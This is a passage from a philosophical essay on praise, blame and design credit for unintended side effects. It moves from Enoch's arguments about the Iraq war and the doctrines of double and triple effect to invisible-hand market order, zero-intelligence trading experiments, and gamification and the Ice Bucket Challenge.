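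In his moral example, Dave hates Bob and wants him dead, but would never commit murder because he knows it is wrong. One morning he sees Bob about to launch a serious, unjustified attack on a third man, Andy. Dave does not care about Andy, but he sees his opportunity and kills Bob, which saves Andy. He would not have killed Bob except to defend Andy, and he would not have defended Andy if he had not hated Bob.

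Enoch argues that Dave is less blameworthy than someone who would have killed Bob regardless, and perhaps not blameworthy for the act at all, because his respect for morality determined whether he did it. Dave could cite Andy's rescue in his defence without hypocrisy, because the rescue made the difference to whether he acted and was not just a lucky result. Conditions of action can therefore help to justify an act, even if effects that played no part in the decision cannot.

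The example is convincing about blame, but less so about praise. Dave deserves some credit for holding back on the mornings when killing Bob would have been murder. It is hard to see why he deserves any for saving Andy, since he cared about that only because it made killing Bob permissible. An agent who would have cancelled a plan without some benefit may care about the people who benefit, or may only want to avoid doing wrong. The chairman who would have dropped his programme if it had not helped the environment deserves more praise if he cared about the people who benefit than if he only wanted to avoid doing wrong.

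Enoch suggests that Blair's speech fits the same pattern. On this reading, Blair would not have gone to war for the Iraqis alone, but the moral case against war would also have kept him from going to war for the UN resolutions alone. Relief for the Iraqis would then have been a condition of the war. Enoch says he cannot answer the historical question of whether this was true.

Blair's words do not settle whether Britain would have gone to war without expecting to help Iraqis. He said that removing Saddam Hussein would let Britain act with a clear conscience, which is weaker than saying that Britain would otherwise have stayed out. A person can welcome a reason that eases his conscience and still act without it. Better evidence would be a record from early 2003 showing what the cabinet would have done if it had expected the war to leave Iraqis no better off.

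Cryer and Simester anticipated a version of this objection. They concede in a footnote that the benefits may have been a "but-for" condition, by offsetting civilian deaths that might otherwise have deterred the governments. They answer that this is not the right kind of role, because the benefits were not the end for which the states acted. Enoch points out that they do not say what the right kind of role is or why only an end can have it.

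He also finds Cryer and Simester's view inconsistent. If it is hypocritical to defend an invasion by citing a benefit that did not motivate you, it should be just as hypocritical to defend the civilian deaths that way, yet they allow this. They could answer that the test for side effects is about reasonable risk, not motive. But then the charge of hypocrisy adds little to their argument, which rests on the idea that the licence to commit a wrong should be as narrow as possible.

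### The doctrine of triple effect

Enoch takes the idea of a condition of action from the philosopher Frances Kamm. In her Party Case, a host wants to have fun with her friends but knows that a party will leave a big mess. She would not hold the party if she had to clean up alone, but she expects her guests to feel indebted and help, so she goes ahead. She gives the party partly because her guests will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel that way.

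The doctrine of double effect distinguishes between intending an effect and foreseeing it. Kamm adds a third category, acting because an effect will occur, so she calls her version the doctrine of triple effect. Pruss (2020), in *Reducing Triple Effect to Double Effect*, states it roughly as follows: it is sometimes permissible to do something that has a good intended effect and a foreseen bad one, where the bad effect leads to a further good that the agent does not intend but counts among her reasons. In the party example, the intended good is the fun, the bad effect is the mess, and the further good is the guests' help in clearing it up.

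Kamm used the doctrine to answer a problem that Judith Jarvis Thomson had raised with her Loop Case. In the ordinary trolley case, the death of the one person on the side track is a side effect, since the five would be just as safe if that track were empty. In the Loop Case, the side track rejoins the main line behind the five, so the trolley would kill them if that person's body did not stop it. Many people think turning the trolley is still permissible, and Thomson asked what difference a bit of extra track could make. But hitting the one person is now necessary for saving the five, so double effect seems to forbid turning the trolley.

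In *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*, Liao reconstructs Kamm's solution, which divides the case into two problems. The first is that the trolley is about to hit the five from the front, which the bystander solves by turning it. The second is that the turned trolley would threaten the five from behind, but the presence of the one removes this threat. The bystander therefore turns the trolley because it will hit the one, but not in order to hit him. To show that she does not intend to hit him, Kamm imagines that the trolley would jump over him unless somebody gave it an extra push. A bystander who intended to hit him would give the push, but the bystander in the Loop Case need not be willing to. She could even turn the trolley and then, without inconsistency, try to pull him out of the way.

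Liao first objects that nobody in this situation would aim to stop the trolley from hitting the five from the front. The trolley would also kill them if it hit them from behind, so the aim must be to stop it from hitting them at all, and hitting the one is a means to that. The party case is different because having fun and avoiding a mess are plausibly separate concerns.

He also attacks the test of the extra push. Suppose that our mortal enemy asks us at a party to pass a tray of nuts, not knowing that it contains a kind to which he is deathly allergic. We see the chance to kill him and pass the tray. We clearly intend to kill him, even though we had not planned it or looked for a way to do it, and would not try anything else if he ate none.

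Liao also objects that the distinction may not matter morally even where it can be drawn. He imagines inviting a very rich friend to an expensive restaurant. We want his company, but we would not go if we expected to pay, and we foresee that he will insist on paying. We are not inviting him in order to make him pay, yet we seem to be taking advantage of him. The host in the Party Case may also be taking advantage of her guests.

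These objections are strong against Kamm's solution to the Loop Case but weaker against Enoch, who says that his argument does not depend on her doctrine and notes that Kamm herself ends up rejecting it. Liao worries about agents who rely on a harm to somebody, such as a collision or an unwanted bill, whereas the condition in Enoch's argument is a benefit. A government that goes to war only because it will also free people from torture does not exploit those people by relying on their freedom. The separate charge that it exploits or wrongs the civilians it kills may well be true.

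In *Intentions, motives and the doctrine of double effect*, Masek (2010) argues that the distinction has moral weight. His defence rests on the view that the permissibility of an act depends at least partly on how it forms the agent's character, not on intuitions about contrived cases. This view is easier to apply to a person like Dave than to a state like the United Kingdom.

### Do a state's intentions matter?

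Enoch is more tentative about his remaining reply, which he calls a nagging worry. Critics of double effect doubt that the difference between intending an effect and foreseeing it matters morally, and he suspects it matters even less when the agent is a state.

It is at least plausible that a person's good will has value in itself, or that there is something particularly bad about a person's bad will. But a state's intention is a partly artificial product of many people's mental states, institutional rules and political compromises. One minister may want to disarm Iraq, another to please the American president and a third to help the Iraqis, and all three vote for war. It is hard to believe that the morality of the invasion depends on how we combine their motives into a single intention.

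Enoch also thinks that states have wider responsibilities than individuals do. A private person may perhaps attend to her own conduct and disregard its further consequences, but a government's job requires it to take all the expected consequences of its actions into account. If so, every expected consequence of a war is relevant in the same way. Even a side effect that was nobody's reason for invading could help to justify the invasion, and the civilian deaths and any later disorder that the government could have expected would count against it.

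Governments' purposes can be discovered, however. The lawyer Anthony D'Amato argued that international law cannot demand a proper motive because nobody can tell why a state acts. Cryer and Simester answer that this turns a difficulty about evidence into a legal rule. They point out that American courts already examine purposes. When a law limits a fundamental right, the government has to show that it passed the law for an essential purpose. For most other laws, a conceivable legitimate purpose is enough, even if it was not the real one. A war is surely closer to a law that limits a fundamental right.

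This shows that courts can hold governments to their reasons, but it doesn't show that those reasons matter apart from their effects. Perhaps they matter mostly as a guide to what a government will do next. A government that invades to destroy weapons has less reason to prepare to run hospitals and police stations afterwards than one that invades to help the inhabitants. Enoch could accept this, because it treats purpose as a way to predict consequences.

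### Which benefits count against the harm of a war

Even if side effects can help to justify a war, some kinds may not count. Just war theory, the main tradition of thought about the morality of war, includes a proportionality condition, which requires that the destruction a war causes not be excessive compared with the relevant good it does. Theorists disagree about which goods are relevant. James Turner Johnson compares the total good with the total evil. Douglas Lackey also counts everything, but allows a war for a just cause unless it does far more harm than good.

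In *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, Hurka argues that the only goods that count toward a war's proportionality are those contained in its just causes. His example is a country that has a just cause for war and is also in a recession, which the war would end, as the Second World War ended the depression of the 1930s. Hurka accepts that the economic benefit is real, but says that it cannot make an otherwise disproportionate war proportionate. He says the same of a boost to scientific research and of the satisfaction of soldiers who are tired of training and want to fight.

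Following Jeff McMahan and Robert McKim, Hurka divides just causes into two kinds. A sufficient cause, such as resisting aggression or stopping genocide, can justify going to war by itself. A contributing cause adds weight to the case for war, but only once there is a sufficient one. Hurka thinks most people would say that the Taliban's repression of Afghan women was not enough to justify a war. But once the Taliban's harbouring of terrorists had supplied a sufficient cause, the improvement in women's lives counted in the war's favour. He compares this with punishment, where we may not imprison someone just because he is likely to commit crimes, but once he has committed one, a judge may consider the crimes that a prison sentence would prevent.

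Whether a benefit counts also depends on how it comes about. After the Gulf War of 1991, it looked as if the Oslo Accords might help to end the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Hurka thinks that peace there would have been the right type of good but would still not have counted towards the Gulf War's proportionality, because it would have come from building a coalition of Western and Arab states, not from achieving the war's aims. In a later paper, *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014), he says that the same benefit can count if it is caused in one way but not if it is caused in another, and that harms an act directly causes sometimes weigh more than the benefits it produces.

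For Iraq, this gives a different answer from Cryer and Simester's. Relief from torture and murder is clearly the right type of good, and it came from removing the government, as the benefit to Afghan women did. If enforcing disarmament was a sufficient cause, the relief of Iraqis could count towards proportionality even though it was not the invading governments' goal. If it was not sufficient, a contributing cause could not take its place, and a defender of the war would have to show that Saddam Hussein's crimes in 2003 were grave enough to be a sufficient cause on their own.

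A consequentialist can challenge an asymmetry that Hurka openly accepts. Economic harms count against a war, but economic benefits do not count in its favor. Suppose that a defensive war will kill 1,000 people, save 900 from the aggressor, and end a recession that would have killed 300 through poverty. The war saves 1,200 lives in total, but Hurka's test leaves out the 300 and compares 900 saved with 1,000 killed. Now suppose that a war will kill 1,000 people, save 1,200 from the aggressor, and cause a recession that kills 300. Hurka's test counts these 300, so it compares 1,200 saved with 1,300 killed. The consequentialist will ask why deaths from poverty matter when a war causes them but not when it prevents them.

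A defender of Hurka can reply that killing people is different from failing to save them, and that not every good can justify killing. Shooting a man to stop him from insulting a friend is grossly disproportionate, even if his kidneys would save two patients. Most people will find that persuasive. A consequentialist may agree that governments should follow Hurka's rule, because leaders who could count any benefit would always find enough to justify a war. But she would be defending the rule by its effects, and would still count the end of a recession in a war's favour.

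The general argument for excluding such goods also has a gap. As McMahan (2014) sets it out, the argument is that if only the goods that make up a just cause can justify war, then other goods, which Kamm calls "non-just-cause goods", cannot count in judging proportionality. But Hurka's own contributing causes cannot justify a war alone, and they still add weight once something else does. He therefore needs a further reason to count the freedom of Afghan women but not the end of a recession. He admits that he can find no feature that all contributing causes share, and calls them items on a list.

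Hurka also says that even if the money spent on the Gulf War could have done more good as aid to Africa, that alone would not have made the war disproportionate. Oberman (2017) disagrees in *War and poverty*. He argues that because relieving poverty saves lives cheaply and war is extremely expensive, it can sometimes be appropriate to count against a war the failure to help people whom the same money could have saved. His argument stays within just war theory, so one need not be a consequentialist to think that Hurka's accounting is incomplete.

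### India in 1971 and Vietnam in 1978–79

In two earlier wars, the humanitarian benefit was much clearer than in Iraq. In 1971 the Pakistani army carried out mass killings in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, and millions of refugees fled to India. India went to war that December after Pakistani air strikes on its airfields, and won in two weeks. Vietnam invaded Cambodia at the end of 1978 after repeated Khmer Rouge attacks across the border. Within weeks it had overthrown the Khmer Rouge regime, under which well over a million people had died. Both invaders claimed self-defence, and both ended mass killing that was still going on. In Iraq, torture and disappearances continued until 2003, but the largest massacres, in 1988 and 1991, were long over.

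For Cryer and Simester, the justification for the Indian and Vietnamese invasions would depend on self-defence, if that was the real reason for them, just as the justification for the Iraq war depends on the resolutions. On Hurka's view, ending the killing would count heavily in favour of both invasions, since stopping genocide is a sufficient cause for war. Many people who hesitate over Iraq will find it hard to believe that the survival of so many Cambodians had no bearing on whether Vietnam's invasion was justified. If they are right, a large enough side effect can help to justify the use of force, and the doubts about Iraq are mainly about how large the benefit was and how much harm the war did.

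A plea of self-defence is also poor evidence of why a government used force. In 1986 the British Foreign Office still reported that the overwhelming majority of legal opinion opposed a right of humanitarian intervention, so a state that wanted to stop a massacre had good reason to plead something else. India's representatives spoke about the suffering in East Bengal. If that suffering was part of why India fought, the rescue was not merely a side effect, and India's legal plea is no reason to withhold praise for it.

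## The market: order that no trader intends

Knobe's chairman and Tony Blair both knew about the benefit they were not aiming at. People in a market usually know much less. A man who sells his old bicycle to the highest bidder wants the money, and does not ask whether the buyer is the person who will give up most for it. Yet when many people trade like this, goods tend to move towards such buyers. This is unintended order, a useful pattern that people's actions produce without any of them aiming at it. Defenders of markets have cited such patterns for three centuries, but it is not obvious who should get credit for them.

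### From a beehive to the price of tin

Bernard Mandeville, a Dutch doctor living in London, published a poem about bees in 1705 and later expanded it into *The Fable of the Bees*. The hive is rich because vain bees buy clothes and dishonest bees keep lawyers and locksmiths in work. Mandeville writes that "every Part was full of Vice, Yet the whole Mass a Paradise". When the god Jove makes the bees honest, trade collapses and the survivors move into a hollow tree. The book's subtitle, *Private Vices, Publick Benefits*, suggests that vice does good unaided, but Mandeville also wrote that vices may become benefits "by the dextrous Management of a skilful Politician", in which case the politician intends the benefit.

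In *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson wrote that nations stumble upon institutions which are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". Nine years later, in *The Wealth of Nations*, Adam Smith described a merchant who invests at home because it feels safer and chooses whatever trade pays best. The merchant "intends only his own gain", but an "invisible hand" leads him to promote "an end which was no part of his intention".

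Smith's claim was more modest than it is often taken to be. In arguing against import restrictions, he said that a merchant pursuing his own interest "frequently" serves society better than when he tries to, not that he always does. AdamSmithWorks' *Spontaneous Order in Adam Smith* (2018) adds that the result depends on the surrounding institutions. A pickpocket, for example, pursues his own interest without benefiting anyone else.

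The Austrian economist Carl Menger asked in 1883 how institutions that serve the common welfare could arise without a common will to establish them. His best-known answer concerned money. A farmer who wants shoes in exchange for wheat has to find a shoemaker who wants wheat, so he does better if he first swaps the wheat for something most people will take, such as silver. Others see him prosper and copy him, which makes silver even easier to pass on. Eventually almost everybody accepts silver as money, though none of them set out to invent money.

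The economist Friedrich Hayek made "spontaneous order" the usual name for such patterns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* discusses his 1945 example, the market for tin. Suppose tin becomes scarcer because a source of supply has gone or somebody has found a new use for it. The price rises, and people who use tin economise on it without needing to know which happened.

Hayek thought that people undervalue this system because nobody invented it. If someone had designed it, he wrote, the world would have acclaimed it as "one of the greatest triumphs of the human mind". *Spontaneous Order* (Sternberg, 2025), a paper for the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs in London, ends with this remark. Hayek was right that lacking a designer doesn't make a system less useful. But some of the acclaim he imagined would be praise for the designer, which doesn't apply to a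 system nobody designed.

### What an invisible-hand explanation explains

The American philosopher Robert Nozick called these accounts "invisible-hand explanations" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). They show how "what looks to be the product of someone's intentional design" came about without anybody intending it. His main example was the state. People in a lawless territory pay agencies to protect them, and customers gradually move to the strongest agency. Eventually one agency dominates the territory and does much of what a government does, though its customers wanted only protection.

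Nozick distinguished filtering processes from equilibrium processes. A filtering process removes whatever does not fit the pattern. Bankruptcy, for example, removes firms that lose money, so the remaining firms may look well planned even if their founders guessed. In an equilibrium process, each person adjusts to local conditions and changes the conditions for others by doing so, as the users of tin do.

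Invisible-hand processes can also produce bad results. One of Nozick's examples was the economist Thomas Schelling's model of housing, in which families who would happily live in a mixed street move away if too few of their neighbours resemble them. Their moves can produce sharply segregated districts that none of them wanted. This explanation has the same form as Menger's explanation of money, so showing that an invisible hand produced an outcome is no argument for that outcome.

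The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit distinguishes two kinds of explanation in *Invisible-Hand Explanations* (1978). Some explain how separate actions add up to a pattern, as Menger's does. Others explain why an institution persists by pointing to what it does for its society. Barry (1982), in *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order*, complains that writers on the subject confuse two similar ideas. He finds the first kind of explanation convincing for markets, because prices coordinate people. He sees no equivalent mechanism for law, and warns that a legal system can survive for a long time and still be a dead end.

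An account of how money arose can support giving causal credit to the traders who first accepted silver. It doesn't show that people kept using money because it was useful, which is a separate claim about why money lasted. Neither account shows that money is worth having, since harmful customs also arise and last.

### Three buyers and three sellers

A small market shows what the invisible hand can and cannot do. Three buyers each want one unit of a good and would pay at most £10, £8 and £5. Three sellers can each supply one unit, at costs of £3, £6 and £9.

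Suppose the price settles at £7. The buyers who value the good at £10 and £8 buy it, and the sellers with costs of £3 and £6 supply it. The third buyer finds the price too high, and the third seller finds it too low. The buyers gain £3 and £1, and the sellers gain £4 and £1, for a total of £9. Any other price between £6 and £8 would divide the gain differently but leave the total the same.

No other set of trades gives a higher total, though each trader considered only whether the price suited him. If only the buyer willing to pay the most and the seller with the lowest cost traded, the total would be 10 − 3 = 7. If all six people traded, it would be 23 − 18 = 5, because the third unit costs more to supply than its buyer would pay for it.

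However, this total measures gains in money, not in well-being. The buyer who offers only £5 may be poorer than the others but need the good more.

Now suppose that each trade also does £5 of damage to people outside the market, perhaps because making the good pollutes their river. Economists call this an externality. Nothing has changed for the six traders, so they make the same two trades for the same reasons and gain the same £9. But the outsiders lose £10, so everyone taken together is £1 worse off than if the market had never opened.

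The best outcome is now a single trade between the buyer who values the good at £10 and the seller whose cost is £3, which leaves £10 − £3 − £5 = £2. A government could bring this about by charging £5 for each trade. The first pair would still trade because they have £7 to share, but the second pair would not because they have only £2. The charge changes the outcome even though the traders are as selfish as before.

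### Programs that bid at random

Smith's merchant tries to make money, but Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, found that a market could do almost as well with traders that did not try. They discovered this by accident. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, recalls that after the stock market crash of 1987, which newspapers blamed on computerised trading, he taught a course on the subject at Carnegie Mellon University. His students wrote trading programs and asked him for one to compete against. He and Dhananjay Gode wrote one line of code that picked prices at random.

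The programs traded in a continuous double auction, a system that many stock exchanges use. Buyers can make bids and sellers can name asking prices at any time, and a trade takes place as soon as a bid meets or exceeds an asking price. There were twelve programs, six buying and six selling, with a private value or cost for each unit. Gode and Sunder compared two versions:

- Unconstrained programs picked any price up to 200, even one that would mean a loss.
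- Constrained programs also picked at random, but buyers never bid above their value for a unit and sellers never asked for less than its cost.

Neither version could remember or learn. The programs traded in 30-second periods, and for comparison, graduate business students traded under the same rules in four-minute periods. Duffy (2004), in *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments*, notes that the program markets also required each trader to deal with its first unit before its second, which is not a normal auction rule and seems to have affected the results.

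Gode and Sunder measured allocative efficiency, which is traders' total gain as a share of the greatest gain possible. According to Ladley's *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (2012), they ran the comparison with five patterns of supply and demand. The students and the constrained programs both came close to 99%, while the unconstrained programs reached no more than about 90%. Gode and Sunder were so surprised that they spent months looking for mistakes in their software. They found many bugs, but none that changed the result.

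Random bids can do this well because the auction favours the right traders. Suppose two buyers from the small market, with values of £10 and £5, each bid at random between £0 and their value. The buyer with the higher value will make the higher bid three times out of four, and the auction gives priority to the higher bid, so she will usually win without being clever or greedy.

Without such a rule, traders can avoid losses and still miss much of the possible gain. In the small market, the £10 buyer could trade with the £9 seller, the £8 buyer with the £6 seller and the £5 buyer with the £3 seller. Nobody would lose, but the gains would be £1 + £2 + £2 = £5 out of a possible £9. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro, 2009) gives a larger example in which such trades capture only 5 of a possible 15.

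Gode and Sunder later worked out how much particular market rules contribute to efficiency. They modelled one buyer and one seller who ought to trade, surrounded by others who could displace them, reducing the total gains from trade. If goods go to people at random, expected efficiency can fall towards zero. If bids are binding and higher bids come first, it cannot fall below 75%. If sellers can also name prices, the minimum rises to 81%.

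### How much did the rules do?

Gode and Sunder concluded that the auction's efficiency came largely from its structure, regardless of the traders' motives or intelligence. Critics have disputed both the evidence about prices and the description of the constraint.

Cliff and Bruten, in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that when supply and demand are not symmetrical, the random programs' average price can be far from the price that economic theory predicts. Gjerstad and Shachat (2021), in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, argue that the programs' prices do not converge at all. In their comparison, the typical spread of prices within a trading period (the standard deviation) was 8.53 for the programs and 1.70 for people. They ask whether anyone would say that the price of wheat had settled if successive contracts sold for $624, $371 and $736.

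This slightly weakens the finding about efficiency, because a price only determines how a buyer and seller share their gain. It weakens Hayek's account of tin more, because if prices jump about like that, a manufacturer cannot tell from them whether tin has become scarce.

Gode and Sunder called the rule against trading at a loss a budget constraint and treated it as discipline that the market imposes. But Gjerstad and Shachat point out that although a market's organisers can turn away a buyer who can't pay, they can't stop her from paying more than the good is worth to her, because they don't know that value. She has to refuse the bad deal herself. Tubaro likewise concludes that the programs have more than zero intelligence. If so, the gap between the constrained and unconstrained programs shows what traders contribute just by refusing to lose money.

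I think the critics are right about the constraint, and Sunder now concludes more cautiously that a "weak pursuit of self-interest may be sufficient".

This claim is still striking, because refusing to lose money takes far less skill and ambition than economists usually assume traders have. The rules therefore contribute more to the result than a simple explanation based on greed implies, though they could not have produced it with traders who would accept any price.

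### Traders, rule-makers or nobody

Each trader in the small market made some difference. Without the buyer who values the good at £10, only one worthwhile trade remains, and the largest possible total gain falls by £4, from £9 to £5. At a price of £7 she keeps £3 of that £4 herself, so her presence adds £1 to everyone else's gains, which is the unintended benefit she could claim causal credit for.

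It is hard to see why she should also be praised for it. Unlike the chairman, she does not foresee the benefit, and she would have bought the good even if buying it had made the others slightly worse off. Sidgwick's utilitarian account of praise supports the same conclusion on different grounds, since she needs no encouragement to do what is already in her interest.

A consequentialist can favour paying people for useful behaviour whatever their motive, because payment produces more of the behaviour. Hayek argued similarly in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) that a free society should pay people according to the value of their results to others, not their moral merit. Nobody can reliably judge how hard a stranger tried or why, and a society that paid for effort would encourage people to do things the hard way. On this view, a baker who cares only about money should earn as much as a kind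 one whose bread is equally good.

This argument is convincing, but it supports rewards only where they reflect the net benefit. The traders who pollute the river earn the same 9 as those who do not. A consequentialist who wants to reward useful behaviour has to charge the polluters for the damage first.

The makers of the rules have a better claim to design credit. Suppose a legislator supports a law of contract because she expects selfish people to make each other richer under it. Enriching each other is a side effect for the traders, but it is her goal. An outcome can therefore be what a system is for even if nobody who produces it intends it. Some app designers rely on other people's side effects in the same way. But the legislator intends only the general pattern. She doesn't know who will buy what, so she gets no design credit for any particular bargain.

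Many rule-makers did not plan even the pattern. Sunder suggests that double auctions may have evolved because they helped the people who used them. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, which repeats the 1993 experiment, finds that the results depend crucially on a previously unnoticed detail of the trading rules. People who adopted such a detail without knowing what it did may have helped cause the efficiency, but they deserve no praise for it.

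Sometimes, then, nobody deserves praise for a good outcome. According to Menger, nobody designed money, and the first people to accept silver were looking after themselves. That doesn't weaken the case for having money, which depends on what money does for people.

### Judging rules by their general results

Hayek thought we should assess rules by their long-run results, not by what they do in each case. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, he proposed that a rule is good if it improves the chances of any person picked at random. A court that enforces a debt may hurt a poor family and help a rich bank. But if courts excused debtors whenever repayment was painful, lenders would stop lending to poor families. Nobody can foresee every case a rule will cover, and people can plan only if they can rely on the rule.

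Barry calls this style of argument "quasi-utilitarian". Its proponents defend institutions by the well-being they produce, but deny that legislators could produce as much by aiming at it directly. A consequentialist can accept the form of the argument, because it is a claim about which rules have the best effects, but she will want evidence in each case.

The argument also partly answers Jeffrey Friedman, who challenged people who count on unforeseen benefits to give a reason for expecting them. Two people normally trade only if both expect to gain, and an auction tends to bring together those with the most to gain. This gives a reason to expect good side effects among the traders, but no reason to expect them for the people who live by the river.

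Another reason, from Hayek, is that groups with better institutions tend to outlast groups with worse ones. AdamSmithWorks, though sympathetic to him, calls this one of his most controversial claims and warns that accepting it risks endorsing whatever survives. A custom may last because it suits the people with the power to keep it.

### Counting the good and excusing the bad

Critics of markets often complain that defenders credit the system when it makes people richer, although nobody intended that result, but say nobody is to blame when it leaves people poor or poisons a river, because nobody intended the harm. In the small market, this means counting the gain of 9 and leaving out the loss of 10. Most people judged Knobe's chairman the opposite way, blaming him for a harmful side effect but hardly praising him for a helpful one.

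Hayek called social justice a "mirage", partly because nobody decides how a market distributes income, so nobody treats the poor unjustly. Even if he is right, this shows only that nobody is to blame for poverty, and by the same reasoning nobody deserves praise for prosperity. Both outcomes still count when we judge whether the market's rules are worth having, whether or not anyone intended them.

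In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek accepted that prices alone cannot deal with harm to outsiders, such as the smoke and noise of factories. Sternberg is less cautious, and uses spontaneous order to challenge regulation on complex problems, including climate change. But greenhouse gases do most of their damage to people who neither buy nor sell the fuel, so this is a clear example of harm that traders have no reason to consider.

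Sternberg also cites Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel Prize in economics for showing that communities can manage shared pastures and fisheries without a government taking control. This is good evidence against the view that only the state can protect such resources. It is weaker evidence for spontaneous order, because many of Ostrom's communities met, agreed on rules and punished people who broke them. Sternberg herself says that committee decisions are not spontaneous.

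Critics of markets can also be inconsistent, blaming markets for every harm and treating every benefit as luck. Both sides can correct this by counting all the effects when judging the rules and considering what people knew when judging the people. The legislators who first allowed trade in the small market may not have known about the damage to the river. Once they learn that each sale does £5 worth of damage, they foresee the harm, and if they then leave the rule unchanged, they are in much the same position as the chairman.

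## Running apps and charity challenges: designers who rely on other people's side effects

A legislator who drafts contract law may rely on selfish traders to make each other richer. Companies now rely on strangers similarly through gamification, which means adding points, badges, rankings and other game features to activities that are not games. The first example in Nyholm (2024), *Gamification, Side Effects, and Praise and Blame for Outcomes*, is a running app that he, his wife and his father-in-law use. The app gives them badges for running more than usual and ranks them by how much they run. The contest makes them run more, and they get healthier as a side effect. They also now associate running with the shoe brand behind the app, so they think of that brand first when they need new gear. Nyholm presumes that this association is the company's main aim, and that the company may also want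 data about people's exercise.

In the cases that interest Nyholm, a designer sets up a game in which players pursue points or attention, and their play produces an outcome that the designer wanted but the players were not aiming at. Selling shoes is the company's goal but only a side effect of the runners' contest. The same outcome can be a side effect for one player and a goal for another. Someone who knows that she never exercises without a rival may download the app and use the contest as a means to better health.

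Players may also dislike the game. Disneyland's hotels in Anaheim, California, ranked their housekeepers on a large screen that the staff called "the electronic whip". *More than just a game* (Kim and Werbach, 2016) reports that some housekeepers skipped bathroom breaks.

### Who designed the ice bucket challenge?

In the summer of 2014, millions of people filmed themselves tipping ice water over their heads and dared their friends to do the same. They did it in the name of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells in the brain and spinal cord. In the early version that Fortune (2024) describes, the dare was to take the soaking or give to charity, so people who took the soaking did not have to donate.

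The ALS Association, an American charity, says the Ice Bucket Challenge led to 17 million posts and raised $200 million worldwide. That is about $12 a post, which fits the suspicion that many people gave little or nothing, though an average cannot prove it. The Associated Press reports another estimate, of $135 million in the United States and $220 million worldwide, in *Chris Johnson seeking revival of Ice Bucket Challenge* (2026).

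The ALS Association says that money from the Ice Bucket Challenge sped up research, doubled its network of clinics and paid for assistive technology. In *The Ice Bucket Challenge Is Back* (2026), it puts its share at $115 million and mentions the first treatment for a specific genetic form of the disease. A charity has an interest in telling donors that their money worked, and a list of advances since 2014 does not show which of them depended on the challenge. But so much money probably made some difference.

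The challenge's designer is harder to identify. Levin (2014) looked for an inventor in *Who Invented the Ice Bucket Challenge?* and did not find one. Swimmers in Boston had been plunging into icy water since at least 1904. In March 2014, people in Tennessee filmed themselves jumping into freezing water to raise money for a service dog for a toddler with diabetes. That June, a motocross racer issued an ice bucket challenge to help pay for his nephew's medical care, and professional golfers were soaking themselves too. On 14 July, a golfer named Chris Kennedy became the first to tie the dare to ALS, which his wife's cousin's husband had. The challenge then reached Pat Quinn and Pete Frates, two young men with the disease, and Frates challenged famous athletes.

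The challenge spread by copying, and people kept the dare while changing the cause, so nobody designed it the way an engineer designs street lighting. The ALS Association calls it "an organic movement" and says that Kennedy could not have foreseen its impact. But Quinn and Frates used a game that already worked to help people with ALS, so the money for ALS was intended. They deserve design credit for that use, much as a later council could claim it for keeping street lamps to deter burglars. Anybody who nominated a friend to spread the word was also a designer on a small scale.

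### How a designer seems to escape blame

Nyholm judges players and designers by three premises:

1. People answer chiefly for the effects of their own actions, and less for the effects of other people's. Nyholm takes this from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who argued that utilitarians ignore it.
2. A person who merely foresees a good effect earns little praise for it, whereas a person who merely foresees a harm can be to blame for it. This is how Nyholm reads the Knobe effect.
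3. A person who aims at a harm is open to harsher criticism than one who causes it as a side effect. This is his version of double effect.

Suppose that the running app's real business is selling exercise data to insurers, who use it to decide which strangers to charge more. The runners know this but only want to win. They are responsible by Williams's premise, since their running produces the data. They foresee the harm, which is enough for some blame, though less than if they were aiming at it. The company is aiming at it, but can say that it did none of the running and that what the runners do is up to them. The three premises then seem to blame the runners more clearly than the people who planned the scheme.

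Nyholm connects this with what Rubel and colleagues call agency laundering, in which a company gets other people or a technology to do what it wants and then says that they did it. Nyholm keeps all three premises, though one could reject one of them, perhaps because all three suit individuals better than organisations. Nyholm instead redescribes the designer's aim. The company aims to lead players to act in ways that produce the data. Leading them is the company's own action, so Williams's premise no longer excuses it, and the company does this on purpose, so it cannot claim the leniency given to side effects.

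The redescription gives the right answer, but it may not be needed. Williams's premise is about who is chiefly responsible, and it doesn't excuse people who work through others. A man who pays for a murder is not excused because someone else did the killing. Nyholm allows that responsibility can weaken when many people produce an outcome together, and one runner's data makes almost no difference to an insurer. But the company collects every runner's data, so its responsibility is not weakened in the same way.

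The redescription also does not cover harms that the designer did not want. The toll on the San Francisco Bay Bridge depends on the time of day, and some drivers stop in a live lane to wait for the cheaper rate. Kim and Werbach treat the toll as a kind of game that rewards drivers for avoiding the rush hour. The bridge's operators do not intend drivers to stop. Kim and Werbach hold that a provider bears some responsibility if it could reasonably have foreseen such behaviour, even if the players bear more. That fits Nyholm's second premise, since a designer can be to blame for a harm that it foresees but does not intend.

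### Why the same argument does not earn the designer praise

Nyholm denies that a company deserves praise for leading people into healthy behaviour just because it would be to blame for leading them into harmful behaviour. The company may be encouraging people to run only so that they will buy its shoes. He thinks designers clearly deserve praise only if their main aim is to get people to do things with good side effects.

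This reflects a difference between praise and blame that has little to do with games. A man who hurts somebody to get rich is no less to blame because he wanted only the money, since his fault is being willing to hurt people for it. Helping somebody for the same reason shows only that he likes money.

This difference affects praise but not design credit. Kim and Werbach describe Keas, a wellness game that employers offered to their staff. It helped employees get healthier, which lowered the employers' healthcare spending. These savings depend on better health, so better health is part of what the game is for, even if an employer cares only about saving money. The shoe company's app, by contrast, would still sell shoes if running did nothing for people's health, as long as they kept running. Better health may therefore be a side effect even from the company's point of view, in which case the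 company gets neither design credit nor praise for it.

### Acting for the right reasons

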